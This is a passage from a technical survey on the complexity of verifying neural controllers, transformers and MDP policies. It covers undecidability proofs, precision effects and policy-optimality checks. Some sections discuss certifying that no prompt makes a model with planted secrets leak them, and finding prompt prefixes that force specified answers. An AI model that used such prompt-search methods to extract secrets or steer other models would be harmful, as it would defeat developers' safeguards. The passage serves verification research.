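A PSPACE algorithm can take exponential time because a program can reuse memory but not time. A 60-bit counter fits in eight bytes but takes more than $10^{18}$ steps to count through all its values. A program with $m$ bits of memory has only $2^m$ possible memory contents, so after at most about that many steps it either stops or starts repeating itself. Polynomial memory therefore guarantees only an exponential limit on running time. The search by halves saves memory by discarding the result of each smaller search, so it has to repeat the same searches many times.

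Limiting the number of steps makes the problem easier. A violation within $k$ steps has a short certificate, the run itself, so if $k$ is written in unary, the search for a violation is in NP. Bounded model checkers use a solver for logical formulas to do this search, which avoids listing the states. This works well for errors that occur soon after the start, but if the solver finds no violation within $k$ steps, one could still occur later unless a separate argument rules it out.

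### A network in the loop

When a neural network controls a physical system, the state usually consists of real numbers, so there is no finite list of states to search. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) models such a system as a loop. At each step, a ReLU network with no memory maps the state of the environment to an action, and a fixed function gives the next state.

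One of their examples is a 1 kg cart on a frictionless track 10 metres long. The network takes the cart's position $p$ and speed $u$ and outputs a force $a$ between −1 and 1 newton, which acts on the cart for one second. The new position is $p+u+a/2$ and the new speed is $u+a$, unless the cart hits an end of the track and stops there.

Suppose a network with two ReLU units applies the force

$$a=\max(0,1-u)-\max(0,-1-u)-1,$$

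which brakes as hard as the limit allows until the cart stops. The cart starts between 4.6 and 5.4 metres with a speed of at most 3 metres per second in either direction, and the specification is that it never hits an end. From the highest speed, it travels 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 metres in the next three seconds and then stands still. Its position therefore always stays between 0.1 and 9.9 metres, and the specification holds.

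A verifier can obtain this result by joining three copies of the loop into one larger network and checking that network. Akintunde and colleagues translate such problems into mixed-integer linear programs, which are sets of linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit has a variable that must be 0 or 1 and shows whether the unit is on. Checking three steps is enough to cover all later ones here because the cart has stopped by then. For other controllers, the state may never settle, and the number of steps needed may be unknown.

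The translation works only if the environment's equations are linear on each of finitely many regions. Another of their examples, a pendulum that the network must keep upright, does not qualify because its equation of motion contains a sine. They replace the sine with a piecewise-linear function. A proof then covers the approximate pendulum, and applying it to the original requires a bound on the difference between the two.

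If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for all such systems whether a run ever reaches a given set of states. The proof stores an arbitrary program's memory in the decimal digits of two numbers, and each pass through the loop carries out one step of the program. Simplifying only the network or only the environment doesn't make the general problem decidable, because the proof still works if the network always chooses the same action and the environment does all the computing, or if the network does all the computing and the environment copies its output.

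Many environments also respond unpredictably. In a standard test problem, an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes in the ice. It chooses a direction but may slide to the left or right of it. A bounded CTL formula is a useful specification for such systems. It covers a limited number of steps and can combine conditions that must hold however the agent slides with conditions that must hold for at least one way it could slide.

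Verifying bounded CTL formulas for neural agents is PSPACE-hard and is in coNEXPTIME, the class of problems whose "no" answers have exponentially long certificates. The upper bound comes from translating the problem into a mixed-integer program, which may need a separate copy of the constraints for every sequence of outcomes. With three outcomes per step, there are about 3.5 billion sequences over 20 steps.

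The hardness proof uses logical formulas in which "for some" and "for all" alternate. At each step, the network selects the next unassigned variable, and the environment sets it to true or false. The specification applies "for some" or "for all" to the outcomes of that step, matching the formula. Once every variable has a value, the network counts the satisfied clauses. If the specification only requires that all runs stay safe for $k$ steps, there is no alternation and the problem is coNP-complete, because a single unsafe run is a short counterexample. The complexity therefore depends on both the uncertainty and how the specification quantifies over it.

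Alternation also arises when the agent doesn't exist yet. In *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, Stewart asks whether any agent can guarantee a goal in a given environment. This is equivalent to asking whether the agent can win a game against the environment. With short runs, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The proof needs only three environment states and two actions, because the environment's response can depend on everything that has happened so far. If runs may be exponentially longer and the agent must keep avoiding bad states, the problem can be as hard as any in EXPSPACE. If runs can be any length, the problem is undecidable.

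### How four numbers can simulate any program

The loop needs very little room to become this hard to verify. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a ReLU network that turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones and then receives its own output as input. Each layer has at most four units, though there may be many layers. The question is whether some starting point in a given box leads to a point in another box within $T$ repetitions. The answer's complexity depends on how the problem gives $T$:

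| Time bound | Complexity | What a certificate for "yes" looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Written in unary | NP-complete | A starting point with polynomially many digits |
| Written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete | A starting point that may need exponentially many digits |
| None | Undecidable | A starting point and a number of steps, with no computable limit on their size |

If the problem gives a single starting point instead of a box, the algorithm doesn't have to guess one, and the version with the time bound written in binary is EXPTIME-complete.

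The proof simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with finitely many internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The first of the four numbers stores the tape to the left of the head. The second stores the machine's internal state followed by the rest of the tape, starting with the symbol under the head. The third is scratch space, and the fourth is used to detect invalid inputs.

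Bournez and colleagues write each tape as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. The tape 011 becomes the digits 1, 3, 3, or

$$\tfrac14+\tfrac3{16}+\tfrac3{64}=0.484375.$$

Ordinary binary digits would not work, because $0.0111\ldots$ and $0.1$ are the same number, and because the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at one half, while the output of a ReLU network can't jump. In base 4, a valid number whose first digit is 1 lies between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac12$, and one whose first digit is 3 lies between $\tfrac34$ and 1. A continuous function can use the gap to rise from one value to the other:

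$$\mathrm{lead}(x)=1+8\max(0,x-\tfrac12)-8\max(0,x-\tfrac34).$$

This gives 1 on the lower interval and 3 on the upper one. The network removes the first digit of $x$ by computing $4x-\mathrm{lead}(x)$, and puts a digit $d$ in front of $y$ by computing $(y+d)/4$.

Suppose the machine reads a 0, replaces it with a 1 and moves right. Leaving out the digits for the internal state, the right part of the tape goes from 0.484375 to $4\times0.484375-1=0.9375$, whose digits are 3, 3. If the left part was 0.25, whose only digit is 1, it becomes $(0.25+3)/4=0.8125$, whose digits are 3, 1. The network has removed the 0 from the right part and added the 1 to the left part. Moving left works the same way in reverse, and further units compute the new symbol and internal state from the machine's rules.

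Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1991 that repeated networks can simulate Turing machines in this way. Applying this to verification is harder because a verification problem covers every point in a box, and almost none of those points are valid tapes. An invalid point could reach the target box for reasons unrelated to the machine. The network can't convert every input into a valid tape first, because the valid numbers are separated by gaps and any continuous function from a box into them is constant.

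The fourth number solves this problem. Before each machine step, the network computes an error that is zero exactly when the leading digits are 1 or 3 and the internal state is valid. It then sets the fourth number to the larger of its previous value and this error. For example, if the left part of the tape is $\tfrac18$, its base-4 digits are 0, 2, so the error is $\tfrac12$. The fourth number then stays at $\tfrac12$ or above, and the run can't reach the target box, which requires it to be 0. Each move of the head brings a new digit to the front, so the network checks every digit before the machine reads it, and digits that the machine never reads don't matter.

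The problem is undecidable even for a single fixed network, because one Turing machine can simulate all others. No single algorithm can decide, for all of that network's infinitely many starting points, whether the run ever reaches the target box.

### The role of exact arithmetic

The assistant with 60 bits of memory can also run for $2^{60}$ steps, yet checking it needs only polynomial memory. The four-number network is harder to check because its numbers can have any number of digits. A Turing machine can use up to $2^n$ tape cells in $2^n$ steps, and the four numbers must store the contents of all of them exactly. Without a time limit, the amount of stored information is unbounded.

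This construction is extremely sensitive to the rounding that real computers do. Each time the network removes a digit, it multiplies the number by 4, so an error of size $\varepsilon$ grows to $4^k\varepsilon$ after $k$ removals. An error of $2^{-53}$, about the precision of standard 64-bit numbers, grows to $\tfrac12$ after 26 removals, by which point the digits are indistinguishable. Rounding to the nearest number that encodes a valid tape doesn't help, because the numbers for two different tapes can be arbitrarily close together.

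A state made of four 64-bit numbers has 256 bits, so every run must repeat a state within $2^{256}$ steps, and reachability is decidable. If the precision is part of the network's description, reachability is also in PSPACE, even with no time bound, by the same argument as for the assistant. The undecidability therefore comes from exact arithmetic. The problem is still hard in practice, since visiting $2^{256}$ states at a billion per second would take more than $10^{60}$ years.

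The NP-hardness holds even without exact arithmetic. Bournez and colleagues consider a version with a tolerance $\delta$, in which the verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within $\delta$ of the target and "no" if every output stays more than $2\delta$ away. Between these cases, either answer is acceptable. For networks with six units per layer, this problem is NP-complete for the usual smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, both for a single pass and for a number of repetitions written in unary. Nobody has proved a NEXPTIME result for smooth functions when the number of repetitions is written in binary, since simulating exponentially many steps would need exponentially many digits of precision.

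The construction also relies on a network that pushes nearby points apart. Some designs prevent this by limiting the weights so that the distance between two points never grows from one repetition to the next, which means the network can't magnify a distant digit until it becomes readable. Bournez and colleagues therefore expect reachability within a time bound to be easier than NEXPTIME for these networks, but they have not proved it. Verification takes polynomial time for networks with one unit per layer, but its complexity for networks with two units per layer is also an open question.

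## Verifying a transformer on every prompt

The networks in the reachability problem have a fixed number of inputs. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, takes text of any length, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The simplest verification question is whether any prompt makes it produce a flagged output, such as an instruction to delete a file without asking. Theorists reduce the output to "yes" if it is flagged and "no" otherwise, and say that the transformer "accepts" the prompts that lead to "yes". They call the question satisfiability or emptiness, because the transformer is safe exactly when the set of accepted prompts is empty. A related question, equivalence, is whether two transformers accept the same prompts, such as the original and compressed versions of a model.

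### Attention

A transformer turns each token into a vector, usually adds information about the token's position, and passes the vectors through several layers. Each layer starts with attention. For each position, attention computes a score for every other position, converts the scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the other positions' vectors. The layer then applies a small ReLU network to the result at each position. The answer comes from the vector at the last position.

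The proofs use three ways of converting scores into weights:

- Softmax attention, which deployed models use, gives a position with score $s$ a weight proportional to $e^s$, so every position gets some weight.
- Average-hard attention divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score.
- Unique-hard attention gives all the weight to one position with the highest score, either the leftmost or the rightmost if there is a tie.

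For the scores 3, 3 and 2, softmax gives weights of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, and average-hard attention gives ½, ½ and 0. Multiplying all the scores by 10 reduces the third softmax weight to about 0.00002. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes such scaling as the usual way to make softmax imitate hard attention. However, scaling cannot break the tie between the first two positions.

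### A prompt can contain a whole computation

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that no algorithm can decide satisfiability for all transformer encoders, which read a whole text and return one answer. Their theorem assumes average-hard attention, exact arithmetic and no limit on prompt length. It also assumes that attention scores can pass through a ReLU network and that the token at position $i$ comes with the numbers $i$ and $0+1+\dots+i$.

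The proof starts from a tiling puzzle. Each token is a tile, and two lists of rules determine which tiles may be next to each other in a row and which may be directly above one another. The rows form a triangle, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. The puzzle is to decide whether some triangle obeys the rules and has the required first and last tiles. This is undecidable because the rows can represent the successive memory contents of an arbitrary program, with the last tile showing that the program has halted.

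A four-layer transformer checks a prompt that lists the tiles row by row. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column, the third compares neighbouring tiles, and the fourth collects the results. Counting rows from 0, row $i$ has $i+1$ tiles, so the transformer finds a tile's neighbour in the next row by attending to the position $i+1$ places later.

The transformer checks a record of the program's run, supplied in the prompt, rather than running the program itself. Checking one record takes little compute, but deciding whether any valid record exists is as hard as the halting problem. The theorem still holds if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. For a prompt of a million tokens, the largest position sum is about $5\times10^{11}$, which takes 39 bits.

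Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether the same is true of softmax. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that it is, even for transformers with just two attention layers and no positional information. Their transformers give all positions the same score, so softmax computes plain averages.

Suppose a prompt contains three a's, four b's, twelve c's and an end marker, 20 tokens in total. The first layer computes the share of a's, 3/20. A ReLU network keeps this value at the four b's and replaces it with 0 elsewhere, and the second layer averages again, which gives $4\times\frac{3}{20}\div 20=\frac{12}{400}$. The same steps for the twelve c's and the end marker also give $\frac{12}{400}$. The two results are equal because $3\times4=12$, so the transformer has checked the equation $xy=z$ for the numbers of a's, b's and c's. Every polynomial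 equation can be broken down into quadratic ones. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions.

Transformers can learn to approximate similar functions. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained small softmax models to decide whether the number of b's in a text is at most the $k$-th power of the number of a's, for $k$ from 1 to 5. The models were right at least 99% of the time on texts of up to 500 tokens, the lengths they had trained on, and 94–97% on texts of 501 to 1,000 tokens. The undecidability proof, however, requires exact answers at every length.

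### Rounding makes the question decidable

If a computer rounds attention weights to a fixed number of bits, a transformer can no longer average over arbitrarily long prompts. With ten binary places, for example, a weight of 1/3,000 becomes 0.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange studied encoders that compute with a fixed number of bits and whose position information repeats after a fixed period. If such an encoder accepts any prompt, it accepts one of at most exponential length, because any longer prompt contains a stretch that can be cut out without changing the rounded results. A nondeterministic program can therefore guess a prompt within that length and run the encoder on it, which places satisfiability in NEXPTIME. This upper bound holds for both softmax and average-hard attention.

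They also proved that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard if the position information can be any function, which rules out a polynomial-time verifier even if P equals NP. The proof uses average-hard attention and arithmetic that caps numbers at the largest possible value.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) found in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that whether emptiness is decidable depends on rounding inside attention. If a transformer rounds everything except its attention computations to a fixed number of bits, emptiness is undecidable for two layers. If it rounds inside attention too, checking prompts up to an exponential length is enough. Sometimes prompts that long must be checked, since a one-layer transformer with $p$ bits of precision can accept exactly the prompts that contain some token at least $2^p$ times. For $p=20$, a tester could try every prompt of up to a million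 tokens and find none that the transformer accepts.

### Why a small transformer may need an enormous prompt

The shortest prompt that a transformer with unique-hard attention accepts can be doubly exponentially long. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that emptiness and equivalence are both EXPSPACE-complete for these transformers. The transformers in the proof have ReLU layers and rational weights. Each attention layer can mask either later or earlier positions, and the model has no other information about positions. The results also hold if every number has a fixed number of bits.

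The prompts in this proof list snapshots of a computer's memory, like the runs in the hardness proof for LTL, but here each cell has its address written in front of it. With two address bits, a snapshot has four cells, and the first two snapshots might be "00:0 01:0 10:0 11:0" and "00:0 01:0 10:0 11:1". The transformer checks that the addresses count upwards by comparing each address only with the one before it. It also compares each cell with the same cell in the previous snapshot. To find that cell, attention gives the highest score to earlier positions with the same address and chooses the rightmost of them.

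The transformer's size grows only polynomially with the number of address bits $N$, but each snapshot has $2^N$ cells. Suppose the transformer accepts a prompt only if its snapshots count in binary from all zeros to all ones. The prompt then needs at least $2^{2^N}$ snapshots:

| Address bits | Cells per snapshot | Snapshots needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion |
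| 10 | 1,024 | $1.8\times10^{308}$ |

The actual proof uses a Turing machine to count, which takes even more snapshots. Replacing the counter with other programs that use exponential memory shows that emptiness is EXPSPACE-hard.

The same example shows that a transformer can be far shorter than other descriptions of the same set of prompts. A finite automaton reads a text one token at a time, and its only memory is its current state. If it accepts any text, it accepts one with fewer tokens than it has states, because a longer text makes it visit some state twice, and the tokens read between the two visits can be removed. An automaton that accepts the same prompts as the transformer with ten address bits therefore needs more than $10^{308}$ states. Emptiness is easy to check for a given automaton, but this one has too many states to write down.

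For the upper bound, Bergsträßer and colleagues translate the transformer into an LTL formula of at most exponential size. This works because unique-hard attention copies a vector instead of averaging several, so only finitely many different numbers can occur. Checking whether any text satisfies an LTL formula takes memory polynomial in the formula's size, so checking this one takes at most exponential memory.

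The hardness depends on being able to find the most recent match. If every layer hides later positions and resolves ties in favour of the leftmost position, the problem is in NEXPTIME. Softmax has no rule for ties. With the rounding that Yang and colleagues assume, the shortest accepted prompt is at most exponentially long, so nondeterministic exponential time is again enough to guess it and run the transformer on it. Citing EXPSPACE-completeness as a result about all fixed-precision transformers is therefore misleading, even though the paper's abstract uses that term. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how succinct fixed-precision softmax transformers can be, which may depend on details of the arithmetic. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), even the order in which a computer adds rounded numbers affects which sets of texts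 softmax attention can recognise.

### Prompts of limited length

A deployed model's context window limits how many tokens the model can process at once, which makes satisfiability decidable for any transformer that can be run. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that the problem is NP-complete if the length limit is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary. Membership in these classes requires only that the transformer runs in polynomial time, while the hardness proof uses the same expressive encoders as their undecidability theorem. Unary is the natural choice for a context window because the model has to process every token in the window.

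| Attention | Arithmetic | Prompt length | Does it accept any prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-hard, expressive positions | Exact or logarithmic precision | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Softmax, two layers, no positions | Exact or logarithmic precision | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Unique-hard, with masks | Exact or fixed precision | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Average-hard, arbitrary positions | Fixed precision | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
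| Softmax or average-hard, periodic positions | Fixed precision | Unlimited | In NEXPTIME |
| Average-hard, expressive positions | Exact or logarithmic precision | Limit in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Average-hard, expressive positions | Exact or logarithmic precision | Limit in unary | NP-complete |

Even when prompt length is bounded, the number of possible prompts is enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $100{,}000^{1000}=10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens. A single failing prompt is a short certificate that the model fails verification, since it takes only about 16,600 bits to write down. But *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only query the model may need to query it on every prompt.

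A verifier that can read the weights sometimes needs far less computation than one that runs the model on every prompt. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) examines when one can certify that no prompt makes a model reveal a secret. Suppose a transformer has one attention layer with a single head (one set of attention weights), and the prompt's last token is fixed. Its output is $\beta+A/B$, where $A$ and $B$ are sums with one term per token and $B$ is positive. The output is above 0 exactly when $A+\beta B$ is above 0, and $A+\beta B$ is also a sum with one term per token. The verifier can therefore choose the worst token for each position separately. For 1,000 positions, that takes about $10^8$ small calculations instead of $10^{5000}$ runs.

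With two heads, the output contains two fractions with different denominators, so the choices at different positions can no longer be made independently, and certification becomes coNP-complete. The proof may need exponentially small differences in the output, but Feng and Stiller proved coNP-completeness without them for two layers with one head each. The easy case extends to models whose earlier layers attend only to short stretches of neighbouring tokens, but deployed language models typically have dozens of layers and many heads.

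Verification can be hard even for a single fixed transformer. Feng and Stiller constructed one for which it is coNP-complete to decide whether a given beginning of a prompt is safe with every possible ending. A developer who wants a guarantee that a system prompt is safe with every user message faces this kind of problem. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, studied the reverse task of finding a beginning that makes a softmax language model give specified answers. Deciding whether such a beginning of polynomial length exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and a model that always picks the most likely token.

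### Sampled outputs and tools

Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so almost any output is possible unless the sampling rule discards unlikely tokens. A sensible specification therefore limits the probability of a flagged output, for example to at most 1% on every prompt.

Feng and Stiller represent the random choices as a string of bits that the model receives with the prompt. Even for a single prompt, deciding whether the probability exceeds a fixed limit between 0 and 1 is complete for PP, the class of questions about whether more than half of exponentially many possibilities have some property. Deciding whether the probability stays within the limit for every prompt is complete for coNP$^{\mathrm{PP}}$, the class of questions about whether a PP condition holds for every input. This class lies inside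 PSPACE.

The counting is hard because each sampled token influences the later ones. If the only random choice is a final draw from a table of probabilities, the verifier can add up the probabilities of the flagged entries, and certification is in coNP again. A suspicious prompt is also easier to check if its chance of producing a flagged output is well above the limit, because repeated sampling will then reveal the violation with high probability.

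A model that can write unlimited intermediate text before it answers is Turing-complete, meaning that it can simulate any program. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) explains this result, and *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) covers softmax attention. No algorithm can decide, for every prompt given to such a model, whether a flagged output ever appears. However, *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* notes that the softmax construction is exponentially slower than the program it simulates and needs precision proportional to the program's running time. A model with a fixed context window and fixed precision can't simulate every program on its own.

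With tools for reading and writing files, an assistant can keep most of a computation on disk and only the current step in its window, so the window no longer limits its memory. If the model can reliably follow a small table of rules, it can act as the control unit of a Turing machine, with the disk as the tape. Verifying this agent is the same kind of problem as verifying the assistant with 60 bits of memory if the disk space is fixed, and is undecidable if the space is unlimited. A proof that covers every prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore covers each call to the model, but not the agent's behaviour over many calls.

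### Proofs about actual models

Proofs about trained transformers cover far less than all prompts. Attention multiplies input-dependent quantities together and then applies an exponential function, so a verifier can't guess an activation pattern and solve a linear program, as it can for ReLU networks. Practical tools instead bound what the model can output for inputs close to a given text. The transformer verifiers that Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange list, published between 2019 and 2021, are all incomplete. Bergsträßer and colleagues write that there has been substantial progress on feed-forward networks, but that transformers "remain largely out of reach".

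When the set of prompts is small enough, we can run the model on all of them. Feng and Stiller did this with language models in which they had planted secrets, using 4,096 prompts for each secret. This establishes whether a model reveals its secret on any of those prompts, but even one freely chosen token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would give more prompts than that. They also found that, in 30 cases where a model revealed its secret on at least one of the 4,096 prompts, testing a random 256 of them would have missed every leak about 41% of the time on average.

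The verdict can also depend on how the computer runs the model. For one of 48 combinations of a secret and a fine-tuned model, processing prompts in batches gave a different overall verdict from processing them one at a time. Batching can change the order in which a computer adds rounded numbers, and the resulting tiny difference in the sum can change which token is most likely. A proof about a deployed model therefore has to cover the arithmetic that its hardware performs.

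Another approach is to verify a simpler model in place of the transformer. Agarwal and colleagues approximate a one-layer transformer with a weighted automaton, which is a finite automaton with a number attached to each transition. Their method fills in a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every ending, up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of two tokens, the table has about $10^{20}$ entries. A proof about the automaton would apply to the transformer only to within the approximation error.

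*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses C-RASP, a small programming language that can count tokens and compare the counts, and that theorists use to describe what transformers can learn. Jiang and colleagues translate C-RASP programs into a form that an existing model checker accepts. For 15 of 18 test languages, such as balanced brackets or texts with more a's than b's, their tool found a simplified program and proved it equivalent to the original within its 300-second limit. The proofs took 10 to 91 seconds per language. The tool can't succeed on every program, because emptiness is undecidable for C-RASP too. It also learns its programs from example texts rather than extracting them from trained transformers, and the known translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for idealised models.

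## Verifying that a policy is optimal

Most specifications so far describe behaviour that a system must avoid, whereas optimality compares a policy with every alternative. A Markov decision process (MDP) with 1,000 states and three actions in each has $3^{1000}$, or about $10^{477}$, policies that choose one action per state. Yet if the states are listed individually and future rewards are discounted, 2,000 comparisons are enough to show that one of these policies is optimal. Verification becomes much harder when the horizon is a very large number written in a few digits, when a few variables encode a very large set of states, or when the agent can't see which state it is in.

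### The Bellman equation

In the 1950s Richard Bellman showed how to work out the best total reward over $n$ steps from the best totals over $n-1$ steps. Let $R(s,a)$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability that this action leads to state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number of at most 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by it. The best expected total from state $s$ with $n$ steps left is

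$$v_n(s)=\max_a\Bigl\{R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{n-1}(s')\Bigr\},\qquad v_0(s)=0.$$

Value iteration starts from $v_0$ and applies this equation once for each step of the horizon. An action is optimal with $n$ steps left exactly when it attains the maximum.

Suppose an agent can either take 3 points and stop, or collect 1 point and stay where it is. Without discounting, the equation gives these totals:

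| Steps left | Take 3 and stop | Collect 1 and stay | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 |

The best first action changes when the horizon is two steps. With a longer horizon, the agent should keep collecting until one step is left, then take the 3 points. An optimal policy for a finite horizon may therefore have to depend on how many steps remain, so a verifier that applies the equation has to cover every combination of state and number of remaining steps.

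### Testing one change at a time

With an infinite horizon and $\gamma<1$, there are always equally many steps left, and some optimal policy depends only on the current state. To check such a policy, the verifier first computes its value $v(s)$ in every state by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. It then checks for every state $s$ and every other action $a$ that

$$R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\le v(s).$$

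The policy is optimal in every state exactly when all these inequalities hold. In the example with $\gamma=0.9$, the policy of taking the 3 points immediately fails, because collecting once and then taking them earns $1+0.9\times3=3.7$. The policy of staying forever passes, because it is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$, which is more than the 3 points from taking them instead.

Checking single changes is enough to show that a policy is optimal. The inequalities mean that deviating from the policy for one step and then returning to it never increases the value. Deviating for two steps can't increase it either, because dropping the later deviation loses nothing and leaves only one. The same argument covers any finite number of deviations. A policy that deviates forever differs from one that stops after $k$ steps only in rewards with a weight of $\gamma^k$ or less. This weight shrinks to zero as $k$ grows,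 so deviating forever can't increase the value either.

Finding an optimal policy also takes polynomial time in this setting. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000), in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, give linear programming as the method for systems that run forever. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the problem is P-complete, so using many processors probably doesn't speed it up much. If no action has a random outcome, parallel algorithms can solve it very quickly.

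A popular alternative to linear programming is policy iteration, which repeats the test above and changes the policy wherever the test fails. Ronald Howard's version changes the action in every state where an improvement exists. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this version can take exponentially many rounds, even when transitions are deterministic and the number of actions per state is constant. A version that makes only the single largest improvement in each round needs polynomially many rounds on the same problems. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) gives a polynomial bound for a model that includes ordinary MDPs when the discount factor is fixed. The exponential examples with discounting therefore need discount factors that get closer to 1 as the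 examples grow.

None of this slows down a verifier that already has the policy, because it needs only one round. It can also check someone else's computation. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) extended the model checker Storm to output a certificate with each result. A separate checker, which they proved correct with the proof assistant Isabelle, then confirms the result. They used it to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark collection.

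### A long horizon in a few digits

For a finite horizon $H$, value iteration applies the Bellman equation $H$ times, which takes polynomial time if $H$ is written in unary. For $H$ written in binary, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis noted that exponential time is enough, but the best known lower bound was still the one for short horizons.

More than thirty years later, *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) closed the gap. It proved that deciding whether a given action is an optimal first action is EXPTIME-complete, even though the MDP lists all its states. The problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP.

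Value iteration does not show that the problem is in PSPACE, because although it stores only one number per state, those numbers can have too many digits. A value that halves at every step needs about a trillion binary digits after $2^{40}$ steps. Programs can do some arithmetic on such numbers in polynomial memory by storing their remainders after division by many small primes. However, the Bellman equation takes a maximum at every step, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the larger of two numbers directly from their remainders. A policy that is fixed in advance and simple enough can be evaluated in polynomial memory, because no maximum is needed.

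Proving hardness was also difficult because the set of states is small and only the number of steps is exponential. Proofs of EXPTIME-hardness usually store the exponentially long tape of a Turing machine in an exponentially large set of states. Balaji and colleagues instead store the tape in the digits of the values.

### From a Turing machine to a reward

Their proof is a chain of five translations:

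1. A Turing machine that runs for exponentially many steps becomes a program with a few whole-number counters, which it can add, subtract and compare. The contents of the tape are encoded in the counters.
2. The counter program becomes a fixed list of formulas with "plus", "minus" and "maximum" that a computer applies over and over, without jumps.
3. An extra counter holds an offset, and increasing the offset replaces subtraction.
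4. The remaining formulas become an MDP in which the goal is to be in a target state after exactly $H$ steps.
5. The target becomes a reward.

The second translation has to make a formula without jumps act as if it knew which instruction comes next. For each counter $x$, the formulas keep a companion $Q=px$, where $p$ is the number of the current instruction. The expression

$$\max\bigl(0,\;x+\min(Q-kx,\;kx-Q)\bigr)$$

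equals $x$ if $k=p$ and 0 for any other instruction number $k$. For example, if $x=5$ during instruction 3, then $Q=15$. The expression is 5 for $k=3$, but for $k=2$ it is $\max(0,5-5)=0$. The formulas can therefore contain the updates for all instructions at once, and only the current one has any effect.

In the fourth translation, a random move replaces addition and a choice of action replaces the maximum. A small example has two counters, which start at $x=0$ and $y=1$. In each round, the new $x$ is the larger of $x+y$ and $y+y$, and the new $y$ is $x+x$, both computed from the old values. The MDP has a state $s$ for $x$ and a target state $t$ for $y$. In $s$, the agent can choose a random move, which leads to $s$ or $t$ with equal probability, or it can move to $t$ with certainty. From $t$, it always moves to $s$.

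| Steps left, $n$ | $x$ | $y$ | Best chance of going from $s$ to $t$ in exactly $n$ steps | Best first action in $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2/2 = 1 | jump |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | toss |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 8/8 = 1 | jump |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 12/16 = 0.75 | toss |

The chance is always $x/2^n$, because a random move averages two numbers where the formula adds them. If a start state has one action leading to each of two counters' states, finding the best first action amounts to finding which counter is larger after $H$ rounds. In the full construction, which first action is best depends on whether the Turing machine has halted.

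The last translation splits each step into two halves. The agent receives its reward in the first half if it is in the target state, and otherwise receives a reward of equal discounted value in the second half. Every policy therefore collects the same discounted reward over the complete steps. The horizon falls in the middle of a step, so only an agent in the target state receives the final reward. For two steps and $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the highest expected total from $s$ is $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}\times\tfrac12=\tfrac{41}{32}$, where the factor $\tfrac12$ is the probability of reaching $t$, as given in the table.

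The same theorem covers the simpler goal of reaching a target within $H$ steps with the highest possible probability. Other goals are easier when the horizon is written in binary. Deciding whether the agent can reach a target with certainty within $H$ steps is in P, and deciding whether it can do so after exactly $H$ steps is PSPACE-complete. Balaji and colleagues left open the complexity of deciding whether some policy earns at least a given total reward.

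Later proofs have built on this theorem. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) uses it to prove hardness for agents whose discount factor changes over time, and notes that this hardness also depends on writing the time bound in binary.

### Differences too small to matter

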